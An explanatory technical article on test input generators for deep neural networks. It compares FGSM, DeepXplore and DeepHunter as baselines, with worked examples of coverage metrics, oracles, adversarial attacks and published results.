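# FGSM, DeepXplore and DeepHunter as baselines for testing deep neural networks

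## What is tested and what is counted

Test input generators for deep neural networks produce new inputs meant to make a trained model fail. Most work on images. They usually alter pictures that the model classifies correctly and record the altered versions that it gets wrong. The field dates from about 2017 and borrows heavily from ordinary software testing, where engineers have long fed programs mutated inputs (fuzzing) and measured how much of the code those inputs exercise (coverage).

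Anyone who builds a new generator has to show that it beats older ones, and three methods often serve as baselines. FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, is an attack from machine-learning research that shifts an image's pixels by one small step in the direction that increases the model's error. DeepXplore (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) alters an image until several networks disagree about it. DeepHunter (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) applies rotations, blurs and similar changes to images and keeps the results that exercise new parts of the network.

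Comparisons usually give every tool the same starting images and trained networks, then list in separate tables how many failures each tool found and how much of each network its images exercised. Xie and colleagues report both measures for their own tool, DeepHunter. On LeNet-5, a small network that recognises handwritten digits, it raised neuron coverage from 58.0% to 70.8% and produced about 2,900 images that the network got wrong. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 89 papers and found that 36 report the number or share of failures and 29 report coverage. To interpret either measure, readers need to know how the study defined a wrong output or an exercised neuron.

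### Networks, gradients and seeds

An image classifier is a function that takes pixel values and returns a score for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. In a neural network, the function consists of layers of small computing units called neurons. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2018) describes a neuron as forming a weighted sum of its inputs, adding a constant called the bias, and passing the result through a non-linear activation function. One common activation function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The activation function's result is the neuron's output, which the next layer takes as input.

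During training, an optimiser runs labelled examples through the network and computes a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. It then uses the gradient, the list of partial derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, to adjust each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Afterwards, the developers measure accuracy on a separate test set.

FGSM and DeepXplore turn this procedure around: the weights stay fixed and the image becomes the variable. Write $y = f(\theta, x)$ for the output of any neuron, with $\theta$ for the weights and $x$ for the image. Pei and colleagues define the gradient with respect to the input as

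$$G = \nabla_x f(\theta, x) = \frac{\partial y}{\partial x}$$

The gradient $G$ has one entry for each input value. If the entry for a pixel is 2, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the neuron's output by about 0.02. A tool can use $G$ to change the input in a way that raises whichever output its designer has chosen, such as the score of a wrong class or the output of a hidden neuron that has so far stayed near zero. Computing $G$ requires access to the network's weights. DeepHunter does not use gradients. It transforms the image, runs the network and examines the result.

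A seed is an existing input from which a tool makes new ones. Xie and colleagues drew 1,000 seeds for each of their two smaller datasets and 500 for the largest. They used only images that the network classified correctly, because a misclassified seed would already be a failure. DeepXplore's seeds need no labels, but all the networks under test must give the same answer on each seed. An error-revealing input is a generated input on which the model's output is wrong by the rule the experimenters chose.

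### Oracles

In software testing, an oracle is the rule that decides whether a program's output is correct. For a payroll program, the specification can serve as the oracle. A network that recognises digits has no complete specification, and a newly generated image has no label, so FGSM, DeepXplore and DeepHunter rely on substitutes.

The easiest substitute is to assume that the seed's label carries over. If the seed shows a 7 and the change is small, the new image should still show a 7, and any other prediction counts as an error. Testers call such a change a metamorphic transformation. DeepHunter works this way. Xie and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and chose limits on each transformation so that, in their view, people would still see the same thing. Networks that output a number need a looser rule. Guo and colleagues cite DeepTest, a tool for testing driving models, which allows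 an error in the predicted steering angle up to a chosen multiple of the error on the seeds.

DeepXplore uses differential testing, which avoids the need for labels by giving the same image to several networks that do the same job and treating disagreement as a sign of error. If the image has a single right answer, disagreement between two classifiers proves that at least one is wrong, but not which one. When Pei and colleagues reused their generated images for training, they labelled each one with the majority prediction, assuming the majority was more likely to be right. The method misses images that all the networks misclassify in the same way, and it requires at least two networks.

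The remaining option is to have a person label the input. This is slow and expensive, and for some tasks a person can't determine the label just by looking at the input. Pei and colleagues point out that even a security professional has trouble telling whether a program is malicious without running it. In the survey by Guo and colleagues, 18 studies had people check whether the generated inputs were still valid, half the number that counted errors.

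The choice of oracle can change the error count. Suppose a network outputs 9 for a handwritten 6 turned upside down. An oracle that keeps the original label counts this as an error. Differential testing records no error if the other networks also output 9, and a person would agree with the network. Tools that rotate images stay well short of a half-turn, but a badly sheared 4 raises the same question in a milder form. Error counts from tools with different oracles are therefore not directly comparable.

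### Neuron coverage

Code coverage is nearly useless for neural networks, because the program executes much the same lines for any image. Pei and colleagues found that ten randomly picked test inputs executed 100% of the code in each of fifteen networks but never activated more than 34% of the neurons. They proposed counting activated neurons instead, and neuron coverage (NC) has been the field's reference measure since, though researchers now dispute whether higher coverage means better tests.

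In words, neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. The formula printed in the DeepXplore paper has the wrong quantifier. It uses the symbol for "for all", so that a neuron would count only if it exceeded the threshold on every input. Read literally, that would make coverage a quantity that can only fall or stay level as a tester adds images. The paper's own prose gives the intended meaning, "for at least one input", and the correct form is

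$$NC(T, t) = \frac{|\{\,n \in N : \exists\, x \in T,\ out(n, x) > t\,\}|}{|N|}$$

where $N$ is the set of neurons, $T$ the set of test inputs, $out(n, x)$ the output of neuron $n$ on input $x$, and $t$ the activation threshold.

Consider a network with four neurons and two test inputs:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Input B | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |

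At t = 0, neurons 1, 2 and 4 each exceed the threshold at least once, so coverage is 75%. At t = 0.5 only neurons 1 and 2 do, which gives 50%. At t = 0.75 neuron 1 is alone and coverage drops to 25%. (The misprinted formula would give 50% at t = 0, since only neurons 2 and 4 are above zero on both inputs, and nothing at the two higher thresholds.)

The network and the inputs are the same in all three cases, so a coverage figure means very little without its threshold. Pei and colleagues use thresholds of 0, 0.25 and 0.75 in different experiments of the same paper. Where the layers of a network work in different numerical ranges, they also rescale each layer's outputs to lie between 0 and 1, by subtracting the smallest output and dividing by the difference between the largest and the smallest. Rescaling can change the coverage. If the four neurons above form one layer, neuron 2's output of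 0.6 on input B becomes 1, because it is the largest in its layer, and coverage at t = 0.75 rises from 25% to 50%. After rescaling, the neuron with the largest output in a layer on any given input passes every threshold below 1, however small that output was originally.

### The DeepGauge criteria

A single threshold shows only whether a neuron was on or off. In *DeepGauge*, Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) proposed finer criteria, most of which compare a neuron's behaviour under test with its behaviour on the training data. They run the training set through the network and record each neuron's lowest and highest outputs, $low_n$ and $high_n$. The range between these is the neuron's major function region, and everything outside that range is the neuron's corner-case region.

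For k-multisection coverage they cut each neuron's range into $k$ equal sections $S^n_1, \dots, S^n_k$ and count the sections that at least one test input reaches:

$$KMNC(T, k) = \frac{\sum_{n \in N} |\{\,S^n_i : \exists\, x \in T,\ out(n, x) \in S^n_i\,\}|}{k \times |N|}$$

The table below gives this and three related criteria. The third column shows the results of applying them to inputs A and B above, assuming that the four neurons form one layer and that each stayed between 0 and 0.8 during training. The last column gives the values Ma and colleagues measured on LeNet-5 for the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

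| Criterion | What it measures | Inputs A and B | MNIST test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage (KMNC) | Share of all sections that some output falls into | k = 2: 5 of 8 sections, 62.5% | 68.5% (k = 1,000); 37.2% (k = 10,000) |
| Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) | Share of corner regions reached, counting one below and one above each neuron's range | 0.9 lies above 0.8: 1 of 8 regions, 12.5% | 8.6% |
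| Strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) | Share of neurons that exceeded their training maximum | Neuron 1 only: 1 of 4, 25% | 14.9% |
| Top-k neuron coverage (TKNC) | Share of neurons that ranked among the k strongest of their layer for some input | k = 1: neurons 1 and 2, 50% | 49.3% (k = 1) |

The same 10,000 images thus score from 8.6% to 68.5%, partly because of how the measures are defined. With 10,000 images and 10,000 sections, full k-multisection coverage would require every image to land in a different section of every neuron, which no realistic test set will do. Boundary coverage is also limited in networks that use ReLU, because a neuron whose lowest training output was zero cannot go below zero and so cannot enter its lower corner region. Boundary coverage also depends on where the limits are set. When Ma and colleagues moved both limits outwards by half a standard deviation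 of the neuron's outputs, boundary coverage on LeNet-5 fell from 8.6% to 1.7%.

Ma and colleagues also count top-k patterns, the distinct combinations of the k strongest neurons from each layer, and report the total rather than a percentage. In the example, with k = 1, input A has the pattern "neuron 1" and input B has the pattern "neuron 2", so the count is two. On large networks, almost every input can produce its own pattern, so the count mostly reflects the number of inputs. With k = 1, ResNet-50 showed 4,999 different patterns for 5,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

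DeepHunter can use any of six coverage criteria as feedback: the four in the table, plain neuron coverage, and one based on the k least active neurons in each layer.

### The usual datasets and networks

Most published comparisons use the same few image collections. Of the 89 papers that Guo and colleagues surveyed, 64 use MNIST, 48 use CIFAR-10 and 25 use ImageNet. Many also use the same networks, with LeNet appearing in 50 of the papers, VGG in 44 and ResNet in 41. All three are families of convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors called filters across the image. LeNet is the oldest and by far the smallest.

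| Dataset | Images | Training / test images | Typical networks (neurons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, 28 × 28 pixels, greyscale, 10 classes | 60,000 / 10,000 | LeNet-1 (52), LeNet-4 (148), LeNet-5 (268) |
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles, 32 × 32 pixels, colour, 10 classes | 50,000 / 10,000 | ResNet-20 (2,570), VGG-16 (12,426) |
| ImageNet | Photographs, usually scaled to 224 × 224 pixels, colour, 1,000 classes | over 1 million / 50,000 | VGG-19 (16,168), ResNet-50 (94,059) |

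These networks make few mistakes on ordinary test images. The LeNets that Pei and colleagues tested label between 98.3% and 99.0% of the MNIST test digits correctly, and the two CIFAR-10 networks of Xie and colleagues reach 91.7% and 92.8%. For ImageNet, both groups report top-5 accuracy, a looser measure that counts a prediction as correct if the right label is among the five highest scores. ResNet-50 reached 96.4% in one paper and 92.9% in the other, so the two papers may not have tested it under the same conditions.

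LeNet-1 can have a total of 52 neurons only if each whole filter counts as one neuron, because a single filter computes several hundred values, one at each position in the image. This makes coverage on the small networks very coarse. One neuron in LeNet-1 changes coverage by almost two percentage points, whereas in ResNet-50 it takes more than 900 neurons to change it by one point.

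## FGSM, a one-step attack used as a baseline

FGSM is the oldest of the three baselines. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) to support a claim about why neural networks fail, not as a testing tool. Szegedy and others had recently found adversarial examples, which are images with tiny, deliberately chosen changes that make a network misclassify them. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable to these changes because they behave too much like linear functions. A common guess had been that deep networks are extremely nonlinear, with wrong answers hidden in small pockets between the right ones. If the linear explanation is right, an attacker can work out a damaging change in a single step.

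### The linearity argument

A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of the input values. If $w$ is the list of weights, $x$ the image and $\eta$ the change to the image, the new score is

$$w^\top (x + \eta) = w^\top x + w^\top \eta$$

Suppose no input value may change by more than ε, the perturbation size. The score rises most when ε is added to each input value with a positive weight and subtracted from each with a negative weight. With $n$ input values and an average absolute weight of $m$, the score rises by $\varepsilon m n$. Because ε limits each value separately, the total effect can be larger in a larger image even though no pixel changes more. At ε = 0.007, the score rises by about 5.5$m$ for an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, and by about 1,050$m$ for a 224 × 224 colour photograph, which has 150,528 input values.

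Neural networks are not linear, but many consist of parts that nearly are. ReLU, for example, leaves positive sums unchanged. Designers prefer such parts because they make networks easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore treated the loss as if it were linear close to the image, with the gradient in the role of the weights. This gives the FGSM formula:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

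Here $J$ is the loss, $\theta$ the network's weights and $y$ the correct label. FGSM runs the image through the network once, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, and keeps only the signs. It then raises or lowers the value of every pixel with a non-zero gradient by exactly ε.

For example, a linear model with three input values and weights (2, −1, 3) might predict class A if the score is above zero and class B otherwise. The input (0.5, 0.5, 0.2) belongs to class A and scores 1 − 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. To increase the loss, FGSM has to lower the score, so it decreases the two values with positive weights and increases the one with a negative weight.

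| ε | New input | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.2) | 1.1 | A |
| 0.1 | (0.4, 0.6, 0.1) | 0.5 | A |
| 0.2 | (0.3, 0.7, 0.0) | −0.1 | B |

The absolute weights add up to 6, so the score falls by 6ε and reaches zero at ε = 1.1/6, or about 0.183. With the same model and seed, an experimenter who picks ε = 0.2 therefore records an error, but one who picks 0.1 does not.

Random noise is much less effective. If each of the three values moved up or down by 0.2 at random, only one of the eight possible combinations would change the prediction. With hundreds of pixels, random changes mostly cancel out.

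For a linear model, no change within ε lowers the score more than the one FGSM makes. For a neural network, FGSM only approximates the best change, because the gradient can change between the original image and the altered one. The approximation gets worse as ε grows.

### Error rates and the choice of ε

Goodfellow and colleagues tested several kinds of model:

| Model | Images | ε | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
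|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (linear, two classes) | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| Softmax classifier (linear, ten classes) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The logistic regression model misclassified only 1.6% of the unaltered digits. In a maxout network, each neuron outputs the largest of several weighted sums, so the network is piecewise linear. An RBF (radial basis function) network responds strongly only to inputs near certain stored points and is far from linear. The RBF network made fewer errors than the others, and its confidence in those errors was close to zero, which fits the linearity argument.

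The paper uses 0.25 for MNIST because nearly every pixel is either ink or blank paper, and people can still read the digits after a change of that size on a 0-to-1 scale. Its ImageNet demonstration uses 0.007. The CIFAR-10 value of 0.1 is not on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, because the images had first been rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5.

In software-testing research, *RobOT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) sets FGSM's step size, ε, to 0.3 for MNIST, 0.03 for two other small-image datasets and 0.01 for CIFAR-10. Because ε is thirty times larger for MNIST than for CIFAR-10, FGSM's error rates on the two datasets can't show which model is more fragile. Some papers use the 0-to-255 pixel scale, where an ε of 8 is equivalent to 8/255, or about 0.031, on the 0-to-1 scale.

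Increasing ε does not always have a large effect. On ImageNet, the error rate under FGSM stayed between about 63% and 69% as ε went from 2 to 32 on the 0-to-255 scale, according to figures from Kurakin and colleagues cited in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018). An ε above 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale makes no sense, because it lets an attacker turn any image uniformly grey, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They cite an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 using FGSM alone. No classifier can recognise uniformly grey images, so that result must reflect the weakness of the attack.

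### Why testing papers use FGSM

FGSM takes little compute because it needs only one pass of back-propagation per image. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) recommends it for tasks that need many adversarial examples. It is also easy to run, and by 2016 a researcher could do so with one function call in CleverHans, an open-source attack library. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) lists ε as the attack's parameter and describes an option to clip the results to the valid pixel range. Reviewers also know the method, which *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) still calls the most widely used adversarial evaluation method in the literature.

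FGSM also fits the usual setup of a testing experiment because it takes a correctly classified seed and returns one altered image, with the seed's label serving as the oracle. Wang and colleagues ran it as a test generator alongside DeepXplore and two later coverage-guided tools, though they called it a weak attack.

However, because FGSM produces only one output per seed, it can find at most 1,000 failures with 1,000 seeds and one value of ε, no matter how fragile the network is. It therefore could not match the roughly 2,900 that DeepHunter found on LeNet-5. The share of seeds for which a tool finds at least one failure is a fairer measure than the total number of failures.

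FGSM also leaves out much of what testing tools are designed to do. It takes one step and stops, whether or not the prediction has changed. It does not target hidden neurons, so any coverage its images add is a by-product. Its output is the seed image plus a pattern of increases and decreases in pixel values that no pen or camera would produce. Goodfellow and colleagues note that developers often train networks on shifted copies of images because they expect such shifts in real data, whereas FGSM's images are unlikely to occur naturally but expose flaws in the model.

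### PGD and AutoAttack

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step. It takes a small step of size $\alpha$, recomputes the gradient at the new image, and steps again:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

The symbol $\Pi$ stands for the projection, which pulls any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back to that limit. PGD takes several steps, so it can follow the gradient as it changes, which FGSM can't. PGD usually starts from a random point within the limit, and a tester can restart it several times and keep the best result.

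Adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images with their correct labels, can make the network much harder to attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on FGSM images and cut its error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that, at large ε, networks trained this way overfit to FGSM images and had no resistance to PGD. So a network that makes few errors under FGSM can still be easy to fool.

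PGD can fail too. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced some failures to its fixed step size and others to the usual loss function. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss can round to zero, leaving PGD no direction to follow. Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the network's scores. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead queries the model up to 5,000 times.

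Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers that had proposed defences. In all but two cases, robust accuracy (the share of images still classified correctly under attack) was lower than the original paper had reported. For 13 models, the drop was more than 10%. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence.

A network without defences shows most clearly how much FGSM misses. In *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023) tested a standard CIFAR-10 network before trying to repair it. The table compares their results with those of Mądry and colleagues for two networks trained on PGD images.

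| Attack | Undefended, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | PGD-trained, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | PGD-trained, MNIST, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 87.3% | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 30.5% | 56.1% | 95.6% |
| PGD | 0% | 45.8% | 89.3% |
| AutoAttack | 0% | not tested | not tested |

The undefended network withstood FGSM's small changes on 30.5% of images, but PGD could fool it on every one of them. A new tool could therefore break 40% more seeds than FGSM on this network and still break fewer than PGD. The gap between FGSM and PGD is smaller on the PGD-trained networks, at 10.3 and 6.3 percentage points.

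### Natural changes and worst-case changes

Developers of tools that rotate, blur or brighten images can fairly say that their tools have a different purpose. PGD and AutoAttack search for the worst change an attacker could make within ε, while a tool like DeepHunter searches for failures under changes that might happen by accident. Ghamizi and colleagues found that the same undefended network that scored 0% under PGD scored 57.5% on images with common corruptions such as changes in brightness. The second score is more useful to someone who expects bad lighting but no attackers.

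The two kinds of tool also search different sets of images. Moving a handwritten digit one pixel to the right can turn a black pixel white, a change of 1 on the 0-to-1 scale. PGD with ε = 0.3 can change each pixel by at most 0.3, so it cannot produce that image. A tool that only shifts and rotates images cannot add the kind of noise PGD does. Ghamizi and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state which risk they are testing for, such as an attacker with access to the weights or a natural shift in the data, and to choose baselines that match it.

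This reply is sound, but it also weakens the case for FGSM as a baseline. If natural and worst-case changes can't be compared, finding more errors than FGSM doesn't show that a rotation tool is good at finding rotations that cause errors. Random rotations and blurs within the same limits would be a better baseline. The reply also doesn't work for tools that use gradients to make small pixel changes, because PGD searches the same space.

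### Current guidance and fair uses of FGSM

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, including Goodfellow, gave the standard advice in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They wrote that FGSM "was never intended to be a strong attack" and should never be the only attack in an evaluation.

Results from the stronger attacks can depend on how researchers run them. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) summarised a benchmark of 102 attacks on nine networks. They scored each attack from 0 to 100% by how close it came to the best result that all the attacks together achieved. One of AutoAttack's PGD variants scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another, so a paper that reports "PGD" as a baseline needs to name the implementation. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues also recommend giving every attack the same number of passes through the model and plotting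 accuracy against ε.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, apply the same criticism to AutoAttack, which researchers usually run at a single ε. When they varied ε, all ten ImageNet models they ranked moved by at least two places. They suggest using attacks that search for the smallest change that fools the model on each image. In the linear example above, that change would be 0.183. The share of images whose smallest change exceeds ε is the robust accuracy at that ε, so the same results give robust accuracy at every ε. Measuring the smallest change would also help compare test generators on undefended networks. PGD already fools those networks on every seed, so a better tool can't score higher on error count, but tools can still differ in the size of the changes they find.

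Practice is mixed. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a large comparison of image classifiers, still measures robustness with FGSM and PGD and adds AutoAttack as a check. It also cites criticism that AutoAttack's changes to images are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution.

FGSM remains a reasonable choice for some purposes. Failure under FGSM is enough to show that a model is not robust, as *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) notes. At small ε, where the loss is close to linear, Mądry and colleagues found that FGSM's images are close to PGD's. A study that does not claim to offer a defence may not need a stronger attack. *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) makes this argument for using FGSM. Because FGSM needs little compute, the study could train more models and test each at nine values of ε, including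 zero.

FGSM is also useful for catching mistakes. PGD should do at least as well as a single FGSM step, but in the original evaluation of Sabre, a published defence, the network was more accurate after 100 PGD steps than after one FGSM step. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) lists this among the flaws in that evaluation and shows that correcting one line of code broke the defence. The same check works for test generators that make small pixel changes. If a generator uses thousands of queries per seed but causes fewer seeds to be misclassified than FGSM does at the same ε, its search is probably faulty.

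## DeepXplore, which makes several networks disagree

DeepXplore alters an image until several networks disagree about it. Like FGSM, it uses gradients, but it needs no labels and sets no ε. Pei and colleagues designed it to test networks on changes that people can see, such as darker lighting or dirt on the lens. They considered adversarial attacks too narrow for this, because an attack has to keep its changes tiny unless someone checks by hand that the label is still correct.

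### From a seed to a disagreement

DeepXplore starts with at least two networks that do the same job, a set of unlabelled seeds and a desired level of neuron coverage. It then works through the seeds:

1. It takes a seed that all the networks assign to the same class, $c$.
2. It picks one network at random as the target.
3. It picks a neuron that no saved image has activated so far.
4. It computes the gradient, with respect to the image, of an objective that rises when the target's score for $c$ falls, when the other networks' scores for $c$ rise, and when the chosen neuron's output rises.
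5. It adjusts the gradient to respect the constraints on the image, for example that only the brightness may change.
6. It multiplies the gradient by a step size, adds the result to the image and runs the networks again.
7. If the target now disagrees with the others, it saves the image, records which neurons the image activated and moves on to the next seed. Otherwise it goes back to step 3.

After the last seed it starts again with the first, and it stops when the saved images reach the desired coverage. The joint objective in step 4 is

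$$obj(x) = \Big(\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] - \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c]\Big) + \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

where $F_k(x)[c]$ is the score that network $k$ gives to class $c$, $j$ is the target network, and $f_n(x)$ is the output of the chosen neuron.

Suppose three networks give class $c$ scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the third network is the target, and the chosen neuron outputs 0.2. With λ1 = 1 and λ2 = 0.1, one step might change the objective like this:

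| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Target | Neuron | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.02 |
| After | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.85 + 0.75 − 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 1.26 |

The first two networks lost some confidence, but the target lost much more, so the objective rose by 0.24. The scores account for 0.20 of that and the neuron for 0.04. With λ2 = 1, the objective would have risen from 1.2 to 1.8, and two thirds of the increase would have come from the neuron.

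If the target now scores another digit above 0.4, the networks disagree, so the search stops and DeepXplore saves the image. If the remaining 0.6 is split among the other nine digits so that none scores above 0.4, the target still predicts $c$ and the search continues.

### Settings

The user sets λ1, λ2, the step size $s$ and the activation threshold $t$. A larger λ1 puts more weight on lowering the target's score and less on keeping the other networks where they are. A larger λ2 puts more weight on activating new neurons and less on finding disagreements. The step size $s$ sets how far the image moves at each step. Small steps take longer, but large ones can overshoot and oscillate. The activation threshold $t$ determines which neurons still count as inactive. In the example, $t$ must be at least 0.2, because otherwise DeepXplore would not have chosen that neuron. If $t$ is 0.25, the step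 activates it.

Pei and colleagues used a threshold of t = 0 in their main experiments. A ReLU neuron that is inactive at this threshold outputs exactly zero, and a tiny change to the image usually leaves its output at zero. Its gradient is then also zero, so the coverage term gives the search no direction.

The best settings vary by dataset. On ImageNet, DeepXplore took 9.3 seconds to find its first disagreement with a step size of s = 0.01 and 1.06 seconds with s = 10. On MNIST, the smaller step was faster, taking 0.19 seconds instead of 0.62. Pei and colleagues concluded that λ2 = 0.5 tends to be optimal on all five of their datasets, but 0.5 was the smallest value in that experiment, and the search slowed with every increase. They used 0.1 for most of their main runs.

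Gao and Han (2019), in *Automated Testing for Deep Learning Systems with Differential Behavior Criteria*, reimplemented DeepXplore, varied λ1 and λ2 together, and chose λ1 = 2.5 and λ2 = 2.0. This gives coverage twenty times the weight it had in most of the original runs. Most of their timings on MNIST fell between 311 and 365 milliseconds, so the choice was based on small differences. Two papers that list DeepXplore as a baseline may therefore report results from quite different searches.

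### Constraints on the changes

Pei and colleagues wanted the altered inputs to be ones that a camera or a file format could produce. For images they implemented three constraints:

- **Lighting:** DeepXplore averages the gradient over all pixels, then brightens every pixel by the same amount if the average is positive and darkens every pixel if it is negative.
- **One rectangle:** it changes only the pixels inside a single small rectangle, as if something were blocking part of the lens.
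- **Dirt:** it changes several tiny square patches and may only darken them.

For Android apps, DeepXplore may add entries to the manifest, the file that lists an app's components and permissions. It may not delete any, so the app keeps working. In one example, the added entries included permission to make phone calls, and a detector then classified the malicious app as harmless.

Except in their sample pictures, all of Pei and colleagues' image experiments used only the lighting constraint, which makes the search much simpler than the objective suggests. Every image DeepXplore can reach from a seed is the same picture at a different brightness, apart from pixels that have hit pure black or white. On the 0-to-255 scale there are only 510 possible shifts, so a tester could try them all without computing a gradient. In the shorter 2019 version of the paper, Pei and colleagues point to later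 work that enumerates every possible result of certain transformations. Enumeration can also show that no errors exist within the range tested, which a gradient search can't.

DeepXplore's constraints restrict the kind of change but not its total size. FGSM changes each pixel by at most ε, whereas DeepXplore can keep brightening an image until the digit fades into the background. The networks may well disagree about such an image, but we learn little from the disagreement if people can't read the digit either.

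### Disagreements in fifteen networks

Pei and colleagues tested three networks on each of five datasets, with 2,000 randomly chosen seeds per run. On average, DeepXplore found a disagreement within one second on a laptop with a graphics card.

| Dataset | Networks | Differences found |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet-1, LeNet-4, LeNet-5 | 1,073; 1,968; 827 |
| ImageNet | VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-50 | 1,969; 1,976; 1,996 |
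| Driving images | Three versions of Nvidia's DAVE-2, which predicts steering angles | 1,720; 1,866; 1,930 |
| PDF files | Three malware detectors | 1,103; 789; 1,253 |
| Android apps | Three malware detectors | 2,000; 2,000; 2,000 |

DeepXplore found about one difference per seed on the Android and ImageNet networks, so a better tool could find differences for only a slightly larger share of the seeds. The LeNets leave more room for improvement, but their counts are hard to interpret. DeepXplore found more than twice as many differences for LeNet-4 as for LeNet-5, although their test accuracies differ by only 0.4 percentage points. LeNet-1 is the least accurate of the three, yet its count falls between the other two.

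The count also depends on which networks a tester compares. In another experiment, Pei and colleagues paired LeNet-1 with slightly altered versions of it and measured how many steps DeepXplore needed to find a first disagreement. It took about 19 steps when the networks differed by four filters per layer and about 70 when they differed by one filter. It took about 257 steps when the training sets differed by 10,000 images and 616 when they differed by 100. DeepXplore found no disagreement within 1,000 steps when the training sets differed by a single image.

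A tester could therefore lower LeNet-5's count without changing LeNet-5, by comparing it with near-copies of itself. FGSM's error count does not depend on other networks, because FGSM attacks one network at a time.

### Coverage gains and their source

Pei and colleagues compared the neuron coverage of images from DeepXplore, an FGSM-style attack and the unaltered test set. Each group was 1% of the size of the test set, or 100 images for MNIST. Averaged over the experiments, DeepXplore's images covered 34.4% more neurons than the unaltered images and 33.2% more than the attack's. The threshold matters a great deal here too. When Gao and Han measured the coverage of ten error-revealing MNIST inputs, it fell from 95.1% at their lowest threshold to zero at their highest.

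The "random testing" in this comparison means randomly chosen test images. It does not include random changes in brightness, so the comparison can't separate the effect of DeepXplore's search from the effect of making images lighter or darker. A second experiment gives some indication. Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore on MNIST three times without the coverage term (λ2 = 0) and three times with it (λ2 = 1), measuring coverage at t = 0.25:

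| Run | Coverage, λ2 = 0 → 1 | Differences, λ2 = 0 → 1 | Average distance from seed, λ2 = 0 → 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.4% → 70.6% | 871 → 776 | 237.9 → 283.3 |
| 2 | 66.7% → 67.8% | 789 → 680 | 194.6 → 253.2 |
| 3 | 68.9% → 70.2% | 734 → 658 | 170.8 → 182.7 |

With ten times the weight it had in the main MNIST runs, the coverage term raised coverage by just over one percentage point, or about three neurons in LeNet-5. That is less than the 2.7 points by which coverage varied between runs without the term. The term also lowered the number of differences in every run, by 10 to 14%. On MNIST at least, DeepXplore's advantage over ordinary images probably comes mostly from the brightness changes and very little from the coverage term.

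Pei and colleagues read the table differently, arguing that a small gain in coverage made the images much more diverse. They said the coverage term reduced the number of differences because it steered the search away from repeated examples of the same root cause. In their view, that number alone is not a good measure of test quality for vision tasks, because anyone can turn one failing image into many by making tiny changes to it.

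The warning is right, and it applies to the counts in the paper's own main table. The evidence for diversity is weaker. The paper measures diversity by adding up the absolute changes to all pixels between each generated image and its seed, then averaging over the images. This measure doesn't compare the generated images with each other or identify separate causes. Under the lighting constraint, a larger distance means a larger change in brightness. If the pixel values ran from 0 to 1, a distance of 283.3 over 784 pixels would be an average change of 0.36 per pixel, which is more than the ε of 0.3 that Wang and colleagues allowed FGSM on MNIST. The 2019 version of the paper leaves this experiment out.

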